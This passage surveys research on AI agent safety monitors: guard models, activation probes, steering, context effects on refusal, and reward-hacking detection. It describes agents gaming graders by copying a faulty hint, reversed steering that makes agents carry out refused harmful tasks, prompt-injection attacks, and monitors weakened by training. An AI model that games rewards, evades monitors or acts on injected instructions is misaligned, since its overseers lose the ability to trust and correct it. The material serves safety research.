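Barez and colleagues warn that safety-oriented RLHF and adversarial testing are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. This is one reason to monitor a model while it works. Many monitors are guard models, separate language models that read a conversation and label it safe or unsafe. They were built mainly to judge what people and chatbots write, so they are a poor fit for agents that send messages, run code and move money.

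Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, distinguished two ways an agent's actions can be unsafe. In one, a request or action contains something openly harmful. In the other, each message looks innocent but the agent misuses a tool, for example by paying an invoice that the user only asked it to check.

To test the second case, the researchers built pairs of transcripts with identical messages and the same final action, but in one transcript of each pair the tool's description lacked some information. Three guard models did no better than chance at identifying the unsafe transcript. Yet a direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and a direction in general-purpose language models ranked up to 98% correctly. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, ranking accuracy fell to about chance. The direction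 was therefore responding to a mismatch between the action and its tool, not to any change in the text.

The guards' networks had computed information that their outputs did not reflect, a clear example of information that is decodable but apparently unused. The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were almost at right angles, so neither could replace the other. This result and the seven kinds of harm in Olmo make it doubtful that language models have a single direction for danger that a monitor could rely on.

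Jiao and Anderson then trained a probe and more elaborate readouts on complete transcripts from six benchmarks. The table shows the average macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the F1 scores for safe and unsafe transcripts. For the last column, they trained each readout on five benchmarks at a time and tested it on the one left out. They did not retrain AgentDoG, the strongest open guard, for either test.

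| Monitor | All six benchmarks in training | Tested benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG guard | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Multi-layer readout of Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Multi-layer readout of Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The probes' large lead in the middle column nearly disappears on unseen benchmarks, and the Llama probe falls behind the guard. On TraceSafe, the benchmark that supplied the tool-use pairs, the Qwen probe fell from 77.5 to 41.7, below the score of about 50 that random guesses would get on a balanced benchmark. Benchmarks define unsafe behaviour differently, which may explain some of the loss, but a deployed monitor will also encounter cases that its training data did not cover.

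Even the differences in the middle column partly reflect training data, so the researchers fine-tuned all of Qwen3-4B on the transcripts used for the probe. The fine-tuned model scored about 84, better than the linear probe and slightly worse than the multi-layer readout. The probe's clearest advantage is efficiency. It has 5,121 trainable parameters, and the monitor returns a verdict in 40 milliseconds, compared with 215 for one of the guards.

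These monitors read the activations of a separate language model that processes the agent's transcript. They can work with any agent, including one whose weights are secret, but their scores don't measure what the agent itself represented.

### Predicting an unsafe step

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, used a linear probe to read the activations of the acting agent itself. Their agents carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and the probe read the activations just before each command. They used 98 malicious tasks and 96 harmless ones, with separate tasks for fitting and testing. They compared the probe with guards and with large language models that judged the text.

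| Agent's model | Probe's accuracy | Best text-based monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.15% | 96.16% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.46% | 94.92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.35% | 89.53% |

The probe was better in each case, but by at most 6 percentage points. A developer who can't access the activations would lose little on these tasks by reading the text instead.

An earlier warning would be more useful, so the researchers applied the same probe one step before the harmful command. It raised an alarm in 92.31% of cases for Llama and 96.77% for Qwen, compared with 84.62% and 87.10% for the best text-based monitors. These percentages match 12 versus 11 alarms in 13 cases for Llama, and 30 versus 27 in 31 cases for Qwen. The test contained only steps that came before harm, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate, and a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

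Another possible explanation is that the probe recognized malicious tasks instead of predicting that the next command would do damage. The only examples the researchers took from malicious tasks to fit the probe were harmful commands and refusals. They left out the ordinary preparatory steps in those tasks, so fitting never penalized the probe for classifying those steps as harmful. Luo and colleagues describe the result as evidence of feasibility and point out that such examples are scarce.

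They also tested whether the information could change behaviour. When a harmful step came up, they shifted the 10 activations in one layer that mattered most to the probe. The share of harmful steps that went ahead fell from 86% to 13% on average across the three models, while the share of broken outputs, such as endless repetition, rose from 2% to 19%. But another language model chose the strength of each shift by comparing the resulting actions and favouring safe ones, so some of the improvement may come from choosing the best of several attempts.

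A reverse test avoided this problem by using a fixed strength. When the researchers shifted the same activations in the opposite direction at 16 steps where the Llama agent had refused, it carried out the harmful task every time. The Gemma agent did so at 63% of 27 steps. This is good evidence that the selected activations can control refusal, but weaker evidence that they represent harm.

In a prompt injection, the user's request is harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains malicious instructions. The probe did not reliably detect these attacks, so it could not be relied on to trigger the shift. But when the researchers shifted the agent's activations anyway, at the step where the instructions appeared, the attacks' success rate fell from 86.7% to 6.7%.

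### How earlier tasks change the activations

How safely an agent acts can also change within a session. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven language models 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks such as checking a bank balance. Every model was safer after the ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely in 5.7% of cases at the start and 57.8% after 20 tasks, while the safest model, Gemma-4-26B, went from 82.9% to 91.8%.

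The researchers recorded activations as each model began its response, reduced them to two dimensions and drew a straight boundary between cases that ended safely and unsafely. The boundary classified more than 90% of cases correctly. As the number of earlier tasks increased, the activations for the same requests moved from the unsafe side to the safe side.

The activations contribute more to that accuracy for some models than for others. A monitor given only the number of preceding tasks could predict Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour about 61% of the time, so the activations added a lot. For Gemma-4-26B, a rule that always answered "safe" would be right about 88% of the time, so the activations could add little.

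The requests in the history had the most effect. With 20 earlier requests and random text in place of the agent's replies, Llama-3.3-70B's safety rate rose from 24% to 80%. With real replies and random text in place of the requests, it rose only to 26%. None of the ordinary tasks mentioned safety, so the model can hardly have learned anything new about the hazards. The context seems to have changed whether it acted on what it already encoded. A developer who sets a monitor's alarm threshold on fresh sessions should therefore check it on long ones too.

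### Reward hacking and opportunity

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is graded. Like a violation, it is behavior the designers did not want, but the reward encourages it. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* examines agents in a text-based household game and a simulated online shop, both modified to contain exploitable rewards. The agents used models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking, and the tendency to hack rewards carried over into their actions.

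A score based on activations could identify an agent in a state that favoured reward hacking. A high score did not necessarily mean that its next action would be an exploit, since an agent with this tendency may have nothing to exploit at a given step. Predictions of risky steps improved when the monitor also used features of the current decision and the entropy of the model's output,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

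where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next word. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one word and high when it is undecided. The same distinction applies to hazards. A probe may detect that an agent is willing to cross lava, but the risk also depends on whether there is any lava nearby.

A monitor does not need to read activations when the exploit is visible in the output. The arithmetic experiment with the half-billion-parameter model also included a faulty grader, which accepted the answer produced by treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt contained that wrong answer as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time.

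| Method of detecting the copied answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations while the model writes | AUROC 0.998 |
| Size of the answer | AUROC 0.98 |
| Comparing the answer with the hint | 100% correct |
| Probe on activations before the model writes | AUROC 0.565 |

The probe passed a control with scrambled labels, so it had detected real information. But a simple comparison of two numbers did just as well, and the probe performed close to chance before the model started writing, when a warning would have been most useful.

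The researcher then changed the grader to require several lines of working, hoping that the model would learn to disguise the copied answer. Instead, the model learned to do the arithmetic honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and this model never produced the disguised version. Probes might be more valuable where no simple check exists. The experiment used one small model with one run of each kind, so it cannot show how often stronger models disguise what they do.

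### Monitors in use

Text-based monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When more of the computation stays in the activations, a monitor that reads only text has less evidence to use.

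Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, the interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety research body, says more broadly that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

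The results on unseen benchmarks and prompt injections support that caution. A developer who changes a model's safety training should retest its monitors, because the directions they depend on may have changed. Training a model against a monitor can also weaken the information the monitor uses.
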